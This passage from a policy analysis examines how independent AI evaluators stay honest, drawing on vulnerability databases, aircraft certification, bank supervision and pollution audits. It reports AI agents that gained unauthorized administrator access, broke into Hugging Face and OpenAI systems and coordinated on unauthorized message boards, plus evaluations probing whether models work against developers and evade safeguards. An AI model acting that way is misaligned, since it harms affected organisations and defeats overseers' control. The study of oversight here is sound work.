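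NIST's National Vulnerability Database depends on the CVE list. NIST adds details to each CVE entry, such as a severity score and a list of affected products, and publishes the result in the database. CISA also helped pay for this work, with about $3.7 million a year, Cybersecurity Dive reported, so its budget decisions could affect both the list and the database.

The database faltered first, when CISA ended its payments and NIST ran short of analysts, who work for an outside contractor. NIST had two years' notice that it needed a new contractor but did not have adequate staff until late November 2024, according to Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database*. In the first months after NIST cut back in February 2024, it left more than 90% of new entries unanalyzed, according to The Record's *Amid funding cuts, backlog of unanalyzed vulnerabilities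 in gov't database is growing*. Defenders still had the names of the flaws but often lacked the information they use to decide which to fix first.

The temporary outage led to a permanent bottleneck at NIST's vulnerability database. Despite new funding, the backlog grew from about 13,000 entries in 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025, according to The Record's *Inspector general finds NIST mistakes have made vulnerability database ineffective*. NIST worked faster than ever, analyzing nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, but submissions had more than tripled in five years. The database has only 21 analysts, according to Just Security.

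The CVE list nearly stopped adding entries in April 2025. Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported MITRE's warning that its contract would expire on April 16 and that it would add no new entries after that. Within hours, CISA used an option in the $57.8 million contract to extend it by 11 months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* (2025).

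CISA disputes that money was the problem. *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program* calls it "a contract administration issue" that the agency resolved before the contract lapsed. The program never stopped, so there was almost no direct harm. But Hartman's explanation is not very comforting to users, since late paperwork could have halted the list just as a budget cut could.

CVE's position in 2026 is better, though still fragile. CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract, and CVE appears to have become a protected line in CISA's budget, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). The contract's terms are secret, and when a member of CVE's own board asked again in January to see it, MITRE's secretariat could not provide it (CVE Board, 2026). A proposal to write the program into federal law never reached a vote in the full House. Current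 law allows CISA to run CVE but does not specifically require it to, which makes it harder for Congress to hold the agency accountable, a congressional staff member said, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026).

The scare also produced some backups. The security firm VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the system failed, and some board members set up a foundation to explore other ways of running it. The EU's cybersecurity agency now oversees European organizations that assign numbers and has its own database. But that database uses CVE numbers, so it would not fully replace the program.

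The CVE program's workload keeps growing, largely because AI finds flaws so quickly. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reported more than 67,000 new entries by mid-September and a forecast of 96,000 for the year. The French technology site Clubic put the total above 100,000 by mid-November.

In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyze every entry in its overloaded database of software flaws. It now fully analyzes only entries that meet certain criteria, and it moved most of its backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled." To reduce "duplication of effort," it also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the submitter had already supplied one (NIST, 2026). The submitter may be the company that made the faulty software, so NIST's score was sometimes the only outside opinion on how serious the flaw was.

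An AI testing center in the same position might likewise stop repeating developers' own tests. It would then publish Calder's result without checking it, alongside the results it had verified.

### The regulators who grounded the plane first

Aviation regulators rely heavily on one another. The authority in the country that builds an airliner examines the design in detail, and others usually review selected features before they accept its certificate. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and the EU's regulator accepted the plane later that month. Some governments want to rely on each other's AI tests in a similar way.

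The FAA had overlooked the danger in new software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS acted on readings from a single sensor, so a faulty one could trigger it repeatedly. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. A later review by ten aviation authorities found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, and that its staff did not fully understand how the system had changed during development.

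Regulators that accepted the certificate inherited this gap. Brazil's regulator evaluated for itself what pilots needed to learn and listed MCAS among the changes. Boeing had left the system out of the manuals that most pilots received.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA later estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It issued a warning to pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing revised the software. No other major regulator grounded it either. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

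The regulators then stopped acting together. China grounded the plane on March 11. Britain, Australia and the EU banned it the next day, while the FAA maintained that it had no basis for grounding it. Canada acted on the morning of March 13 and the United States that afternoon.

The regulators who first grounded the Boeing 737 MAX acted after two similar crashes of the new model within five months, before they had proof of a common cause. They had not retested the plane or found the flaw before the FAA. They also had less to lose than the FAA, because grounding the plane did not mean admitting a mistake in their own certification. Their independence helped even without a second technical examination, but only after 346 people had died.

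The plane stayed on the ground in the United States for 20 months. The EU's regulator did its own review of the redesigned system and cleared the plane two months after the FAA did. Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers' employees who do certification work.

AI regulators would find this harder to copy. Two crashes are obvious, but a model that helps someone plan an attack may leave no public trace. Banning a model in one country also does not stop people elsewhere from using it to attack that country.

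### Why some failures did more damage than others

| Failure | Who relied on the body | Time until the public knew | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP implants | Over 400,000 women in 68 countries | Years | Other implants, but only through surgery |
| DigiNotar | Almost anyone with a browser | 7 weeks after the first false certificate | Other authorities, within weeks |
| Vulnerability database | Security teams worldwide | Weeks | Partial |
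| CVE contract | Security teams worldwide | Before the failure happened | None ready in April 2025 |
| EU device certificates | Thousands of manufacturers and their patients | Years in advance | None, so the EU extended deadlines |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 59 airlines with 387 planes | First crash after 17 months in service | Other regulators could ban the plane, but not quickly fix it |

The number of people who rely on a body is a poor predictor of how much harm its failure will cause. The CVE list probably had the most dependents, but its near lapse did almost no damage because everyone heard about it in time. PIP's implants reached far fewer people but did lasting harm, because nobody outside the company knew about the gel for years and patients could not easily switch to another product.

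Failures were harder to correct when many parties depended on the certifier. Browsers dropped DigiNotar within days but took years to drop Symantec, and the EU could not let thousands of device certificates expire at once.

Sharing an auditor doesn't change how many companies a failure affects on average, but it means they are all affected at once. Suppose every AI auditor has a 5% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If Calder and its five rivals each have their own auditor, and the auditors fail independently, an average of 0.3 companies a year will have a failed auditor, and there is a 26% chance that at least one will. If all six share an auditor, the average is still 0.3, but there is a 5% chance that all six are affected and a 95% chance that none are.

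When one of six separate auditors fails, the others can take over its client, and differences between their results and its own may reveal the problem. If six companies share an auditor, no other auditor is there to take over the clients or expose the failure, so the harm is more than six times that of one company losing its auditor. The advantage of separate auditors shrinks if they all use the same flawed test, and it disappears if the remaining auditors have no time for another client.

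How quickly someone can undo a bad approval also depends on how the model is released. If customers reach Calder's model only through Calder's servers, the company can withdraw it within hours of learning that the shared chemistry test was wrong. If Calder has published the weights, people will have copies that it cannot recall. A regulator could therefore accept a single shared test for models that stay on the company's servers and require a second, separately built test before a company publishes weights.

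## Can a government evaluator be captured or shut down?

Unlike rating agencies, accounting firms and certifiers, a public institute that tests AI models doesn't have to please a paying client. But it depends on politicians for its money and leaders, and on the companies it tests for much of its information. Either group can use that dependence to influence what the institute finds, or whether it publishes anything.

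### How an industry wins over its regulator

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries often want regulation because a government can do things they can't, such as keep out new competitors. A rule that costs each citizen a dollar a year may be worth millions to a few companies. The companies will hire lobbyists to defend it, while most citizens will never hear of it. One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s, which tended to be stricter where trucks competed more directly with railroads.

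Capture rarely requires a bribe. People move between a regulator and the companies it oversees, a pattern called the *revolving door*, and an official who hopes for a job at Calder may avoid offending it. Regulators also depend on companies for information, and evaluators who have to ask Calder how its model works may come to see the risks the way Calder describes them.

These are reasons for suspicion, but a lenient decision alone does little to prove capture, since the regulator may have been short of staff or leniency may have been right. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard, under which anyone who alleges capture should first say which policy would have served the public, in terms that others can dispute. They should then show that the actual policy moved away from it toward the industry's interests, and that the industry intended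 this and acted to bring it about.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefits of regulation. A weakly captured testing institute would still be worth keeping.

### Why two examiners can be harder to buy than one

Splitting an evaluator's powers can make capture harder. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows this in a model where regulators may collude with the company they oversee. A regulator who knows only part of the company's situation can't tell how much the regulator's silence is worth to the company.

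Suppose Calder, an AI company, wants an examiner to overlook a dangerous ability in its model. The examiner's silence is worth $2 million to Calder in a normal year and $6 million when it is desperate for a successful release, which happens 25% of the time. These numbers are invented, and the payment could be a future job instead of cash. An examiner who sees both the test results and Calder's accounts knows how much to ask for. To keep that examiner honest in every case, the government has to make honesty worth more than $6 million to them, through pay, promotion or the threat of prison.

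If one examiner runs the tests and another reads the accounts, the one running the tests has to guess how much Calder would pay. A demand for $6 million succeeds only 25% of the time, and a refusal could expose the examiner. If an exposed examiner ends up with nothing, that demand brings in $1.5 million on average. A corrupt examiner would do better to ask for $2 million, which Calder would pay in any year. The government therefore only has to make honesty worth slightly more than $2 million to the examiner.

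Laffont and Martimort's result applies when the company would accept the corrupt offer whatever its situation. It weakens if the examiners share what they know, and it offers little protection against a politician who can give both examiners the same order.

Separation also has drawbacks. In a related model, *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) found that a company profits less from its private knowledge when it faces two regulators rather than one, but that the outcome is also less efficient. Laffont's *Multiregulation and Development* reviewed the many trade-offs and warned that "one cannot expect simple answers."

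Keeping AI examiners apart protects against corruption, but it could also cause them to miss dangers. If one examiner learns that Calder's model contains the information needed to make a chemical weapon and another learns that its filter often fails, neither finding may seem alarming enough to stop a release, though an examiner who saw both would worry.

### Two supervisors for the same bank

American banking is a test case with real regulators. A bank can get its charter, or license, from the federal government or from a state. A state-chartered bank has a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Examiners grade each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A bad grade can raise what the bank pays to insure its deposits.

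*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; final version 2014) used a rotation of supervisors to compare the grades that state and federal examiners gave the same banks from 1996 to 2010. Comparing the supervisors' overall average grades would not show which are stricter, because banks choose their charters and a weak bank may choose a lenient supervisor. The rotation followed a 1994 law, which led the two supervisors to take turns at many healthy state-chartered banks. A bank might have a state examiner one year and a federal examiner the next, with 18 months between visits for smaller banks. The schedule determined which supervisor came, whatever the bank's condition.

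Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading more often. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, where examiners have the most discretion. Under federal supervision, banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned less, but their lending grew no more slowly. Some banks began adjusting their books in the six months before a federal visit, so the real difference in strictness is probably larger than the difference in ratings.

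When an early version of the study appeared, state supervisors objected that two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve system. Those ties could have affected how the researchers interpreted the gap, but the researchers had no control over the schedule that made the comparison fair.

The evidence suggests that state examiners were too lenient, rather than federal examiners too strict, and that this leniency delayed necessary action. States with a wider gap between federal and state grades had more bank failures, and their banks repaid less of the government's bailout money after the 2008 crisis. A bank with an unusually wide gap between its past federal and state grades was also about 40% more likely to get into serious trouble later. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself, because the rotation of examiners did not determine which states would be lenient.

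State supervisors were most lenient when the local economy was weak. A one-standard-deviation increase in local unemployment widened the gap by about half. Supervisors were also more lenient in states that spent less of their budget on training or had fewer experienced examiners.

Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the revolving-door explanation. Examiners in lenient states were less likely to move to jobs in finance, perhaps because they were less skilled. The career data came from résumés on a networking site, so this is a rough test. In their 2012 draft, they had listed industry capture as a partial explanation, which shows how hard it is to identify the cause of leniency even with an unusually good comparison.

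The federal supervisors seem to have been stricter partly because they were farther from local jobs and local banks, so their strictness alone doesn't show that AI oversight should be central. A US government institute that tests American AI companies is close to them in the way a state supervisor is close to its largest bank. UK AISI is farther from those companies, although Britain also wants their investment. The study therefore supports having some evaluators outside the country or region that profits most from the industry.

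The switch to rotation also shows that oversight is weaker when two supervisors take turns than when both examine every time. Before the switch, state and federal supervisors both examined a bank every year. Afterward, the bank's grades improved relative to those of similar banks whose supervision had not changed. The stricter examiner came half as often, and the lenient one could undo its work. If two AI institutes took turns examining Calder's models, only one of them would check each model.

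### A regulator that lived on its clients' fees

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) oversaw American savings banks, or thrifts, and was funded by their fees. Large lenders could often change regulators by changing their legal form. Countrywide, one of the country's biggest mortgage lenders, moved to OTS in 2007 by becoming a thrift, because its previous regulators had been stricter. One had increased its scrutiny of Countrywide's property appraisals, and another had criticized a risky type of loan the company sold, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's account, which Agarwal and colleagues cite.

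The largest client of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was Washington Mutual, a $300 billion thrift that supplied 12–15% of the agency's revenue from 2003 to 2008, a Senate investigation found. That is close to the 17% that an AI auditor would get from each company if it worked equally for Calder and its five rivals.

Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in US history. The FDIC, which insured its deposits, saw the danger and pressed for tougher treatment, but the bank's main regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, resisted, and the FDIC could not act quickly enough. Congressional investigators largely blamed the failure on delays caused by the two agencies' inconsistent oversight. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research also points to their poor coordination.

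After the crisis, Congress abolished OTS, a lenient regulator, and in 2011 a larger bank regulator absorbed most of its work. Banks could still choose their regulator, and many small banks then reportedly switched from federal to state charters.

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing center, charges no fees. But its testing agreements with developers are voluntary, so Calder could leave more easily than Countrywide did. If CAISI published an embarrassing report, Calder might withhold its next model. Nobody has shown that any developer has threatened this, but CAISI's staff would know it was possible.

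### Three names in three years

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, in November 2023. Leading companies agreed to let it test their models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It kept testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but he also told it to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. An evaluator that also defends the industry abroad has a conflict of interest, even if nobody interferes with its tests.

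The current name, Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, came into use in autumn 2026, probably because President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence." Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes the order.

The center's leaders have changed even faster than its name. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. A department official said Fall's appointment had been interim from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily, and officials expected to name a permanent head within weeks, but in early November Raman was still running both organizations.

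In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. By then OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, which would be surprising if the company simply wanted a weak evaluator.

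The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If it spent everything on testing 24 models a year, four each from Calder and its five rivals, it would have about $417,000 per model. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, that would pay for only the lowest of their four levels of audit. The center would have nothing left for research or for the standards that other auditors might use.

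### The framework that only companies saw

In June 2026 Trump gave the most important new role in federal AI testing to a different agency. Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full, covers models with advanced hacking abilities. It works in four steps:

1. Several agencies develop a classified test of these abilities and set a threshold.
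2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed it. The order calls them "covered frontier models."
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners."
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access to help protect critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from release to the trusted partners, though they are often described as a review before public release. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. The order doesn't name CAISI, and the secretary of commerce has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST.

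The government had 60 days to design the details. A White House official told Semafor that it finished on time, by August 1. Three days later, officials presented the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, and quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

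In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organizations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to release the framework. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and enable capture. This concern is similar to Stigler's. A small developer that does not know the rules can't prepare for them or decide sensibly whether to take part.

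Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as those run by the nonprofit MITRE, assess the work independently, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

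These research centers don't take money from the developers, and they already have staff and facilities for classified work. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them, and it already pays for much of their work. The centers might catch a technical mistake in the NSA's test, but they would be less able to resist pressure from the department's leaders. MITRE almost lost the contract for its vulnerability list in 2025, which shows how much such a center can depend on one government customer.

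### Closer to the White House

On October 12, 2026, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who leads its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The report, relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), also says that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

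In November, the Associated Press revealed a looser arrangement, in which the center reports informally to a White House office. The AP's sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress the center's findings, perhaps to please the technology industry. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

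Others make a serious argument that closer ties could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. A center with $10 million, no permanent director and no power to require access may be independent mainly because few people need to listen to it. If Kratsios and Cairncross relied on its tests when negotiating with developers, a bad result for Calder would have greater consequences.

But such influence depends on one president's interest in AI and on officials who may want a particular answer. It would also do little for the public unless the center resumed publishing. ABC News contrasts AI testing with federal car safety tests, where government researchers share their crash data and set national standards. Because carmakers and the public can both see the results, a regulator would have trouble hiding a failed test to protect one company.

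The evidence supports some of the critics' claims much better than others:

| Event | Evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Requested access fell from 90 days to 30 | An earlier outline and the signed order | Whether 90 days would have served the public better |
| CAISSI lost two directors in four months | Press reports and a department spokesperson | Why the first lost his job |
| CAISSI's public reports stopped | Press report and questions from Congress | Who decided this, and why |
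| Companies saw the framework but the public did not | Several accounts of the August meeting | What it says, and the reason for secrecy |
| CAISSI officials were asked to report to the White House | Two anonymous former officials, and an earlier report of a similar plan | Which decisions this affects |
| Someone changed a test result | None | Whether it has happened |

### Industry capture or political control?

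The first row of the table comes closest to industry capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. The administration abandoned an earlier version of the order after companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Two weeks later, Trump signed a version that asked for 30 days instead of 90. To establish capture, critics would also have to show that the longer period was better for the public. A 90-day wait would give evaluators more time, but it would also keep defenders from using a model to repair their systems.

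Industry influence often begins before anyone drafts a rule. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials pay attention to. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried most about weak or missing regulation, and about rules that emphasize some goals at the expense of others. The interviews show how informed people think companies gain influence, but they don't measure how often that influence changes a policy.

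Political control can hurt the industry as well as help it. Forlini reported that in June 2026 the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security. The security concerns may have been sound, but the episode shows that an administration can stop a model's release without a licensing law. A president who could also influence the tests could use them to help a friendly company or find a reason to punish a critical one.

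An evaluator captured by the whole industry would probably be too lenient with Calder and all five rivals. One under political control might be lenient with some companies and harsh with others, and its standards might shift after an election. To look for either pattern, outsiders would need published reports with comparable results for every company.

A second evaluator could help, provided the same government can't also restrict its access. When UK AISI and CAISSI test the same American model, a large difference between their results would at least be a reason to question them. But UK AISI lost access for 17 days in September 2026, reportedly at the White House's request, so the US government was able to interrupt the work of both institutes even though they answer to different governments.

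## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Government evaluators depend on politicians, while private auditors usually depend on the companies they audit, which choose them, pay them and decide whether to rehire them. The history of credit ratings and accounting suggests that depending on clients makes auditors lenient, but researchers in those fields mostly had to study changes they didn't control. In India, a group of economists ran an experiment.

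### 473 factories in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hires an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution in its wastewater and chimney emissions, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

The rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to ban a firm that filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

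Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied all 473 factories in two industrial regions that seemed to need such an audit. They randomly chose 233 to audit under new rules for two years, while the other 240 kept the old system. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
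2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%.

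About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the factories under the new rules than in the others. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more honestly at the factories under the new rules. So the false reports did not come from a few dishonest firms that the new system avoided.

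### Four changes at once

Every factory in the treatment group got the whole package, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment, central payment, repeat checks or bonuses caused most of the effect. Some evidence from outside the randomized comparison suggests that the second-year bonuses improved accuracy further.

The package also nearly doubled the auditors' pay, but higher pay alone is a weak explanation because an auditor could have taken the money and kept inventing readings. The researchers estimated that honest work cost an audit firm about 26,000 rupees more per audit, while the average fee rose by only 21,000.

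Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts reinforce one another. Without repeat checks, a factory could still bribe its assigned auditor. If factories could choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business, even with some checks. An assigned auditor who earned too little to cover the laboratory tests would have a reason to skip them. The Gujarat experiment tested these parts together, so it doesn't show whether pooled payment or random assignment would work alone.

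Using the same repeat checks for AI would be fairly cheap. With 24 models a year from Calder and its rivals, repeating 20% of the audits would mean about five extra audits, costing around $2.5 million at $500,000 each. The checks would also make lying risky. If an auditor could gain $1 million from a false report, and a repeat audit would always expose it, a 20% chance of a repeat would keep the auditor honest as long as exposure cost it more than $5 million.

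But a repeat reading is more informative for pollution than for AI. The colleges measured the same chemicals at the same pipe with a method everyone accepted. A second team that reran Calder's chemistry test could catch an auditor who had invented the score, but if the test itself was bad, both teams would get the same wrong answer.

Gujarat's regulator could also cut off a factory's water and electricity for failing to submit an audit, although about 30% of the factories in the study still submitted none in a given year. The researchers who assigned the auditors had no stake in the readings and used money raised for the study. The two-year experiment shows what an honest assigner can achieve, but it didn't test whether an assigner that depends on fees from the AI industry would stay honest for twenty years.

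### No fee, but $400,000 in credits

METR takes no fees from developers, but its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how an evaluator can still depend on one.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the work in unusual detail. OpenAI invited METR to investigate, and on July 29, 2026, the two agreed on seven questions. Six were similar to questions METR had already published for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behavior.

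OpenAI also set the period under investigation, from June 26 to July 13. It explained that a model first gained administrator access to the relevant system on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. These dates left out the unauthorized message boards that agents had been using since May, and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its response.

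Fortune (2026) reported criticism of the investigation's narrow scope and of the investigators' six days at OpenAI's offices, up from a planned two. OpenAI invited the team back twice after METR pointed out gaps in the data in its early drafts, and the number of agent transcripts collected grew from about 285 to about 1,300. METR's freedom to describe those gaps in public may have helped it get more data.

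Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do much of the reading. OpenAI supplied free credits, and METR estimated that it used about $400,000 worth.

Who paid for the credits may matter less than which model METR used. If METR had paid, it would have owed OpenAI less but still had the same AI assistants. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, points out that the model used for the analysis came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. AI judges tend to share mistakes with similar models, and METR warned that its assistants had made errors that it did not notice for some time. Nobody has shown that the assistants favored OpenAI.

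OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It cited intellectual property in limiting direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so METR paraphrased other passages. METR said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from the cases METR noted.

A footnote in METR's report is more worrying. METR writes that it was aware its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that such concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but it shows that an evaluator with no fee to lose still had to consider whether developers would invite it again. A central fund that covered all of METR's costs would not remove that concern.

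### What the embedded evaluators may see

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) made a good case for such access, arguing that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident because the problem arose much earlier in development.

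On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented the pilot as part of its commitments under the White House accord.

Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists these terms:

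- Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and workspace.
- OpenAI must approve the staff who work there, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
- Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of non-public information.
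- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

The last term is a serious restriction, because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one. If Transluce found similar behavior in another internal model, the public would not learn of it from the report. The full version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes over access and redactions. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but still part of the OpenAI group.

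Apollo's larger team of six will stay for four months. They will look for signs that models work against their developers' intentions, and test whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the deal.

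METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's work, by contrast, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A team that helps OpenAI debug its training may well make the models safer, but we should not count it as an outside check in the same way as the others.

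The pilot falls short of Altman's promise, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee outside an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee. This would probably deter employees who want to report a problem quietly.

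OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In September it had also published principles for outside assessors, which include giving the company time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That delay makes sense for a flaw that hackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that OpenAI's own safety tests are poor.

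### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR had better access for its assessment of Anthropic, but the assessment was more heavily redacted. From August to October 2026, a small team spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They reviewed data on staffing, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

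METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material "could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR was also free to share its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

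The redactions did not prevent criticism. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, a view Anthropic is unlikely to have wanted made public.

The redactions made the findings hard to check. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other developers are included. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders cannot weigh them, so they have to trust METR's reading.

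Anthropic has a good reason for secrecy, since details that help rivals build more powerful models faster could also increase the danger. The weakness is that Anthropic benefits from secrecy and also decides what to keep secret. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation without publishing anything sensitive, but Anthropic would have to grant that evaluator access too.

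| Assessment | Money | Access | Publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | No fee; about $400,000 in free credits | OpenAI set the dates and supplied data on request | OpenAI could redact non-public information | METR |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | No fee; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | OpenAI approves staff and decides on further access | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Transluce |
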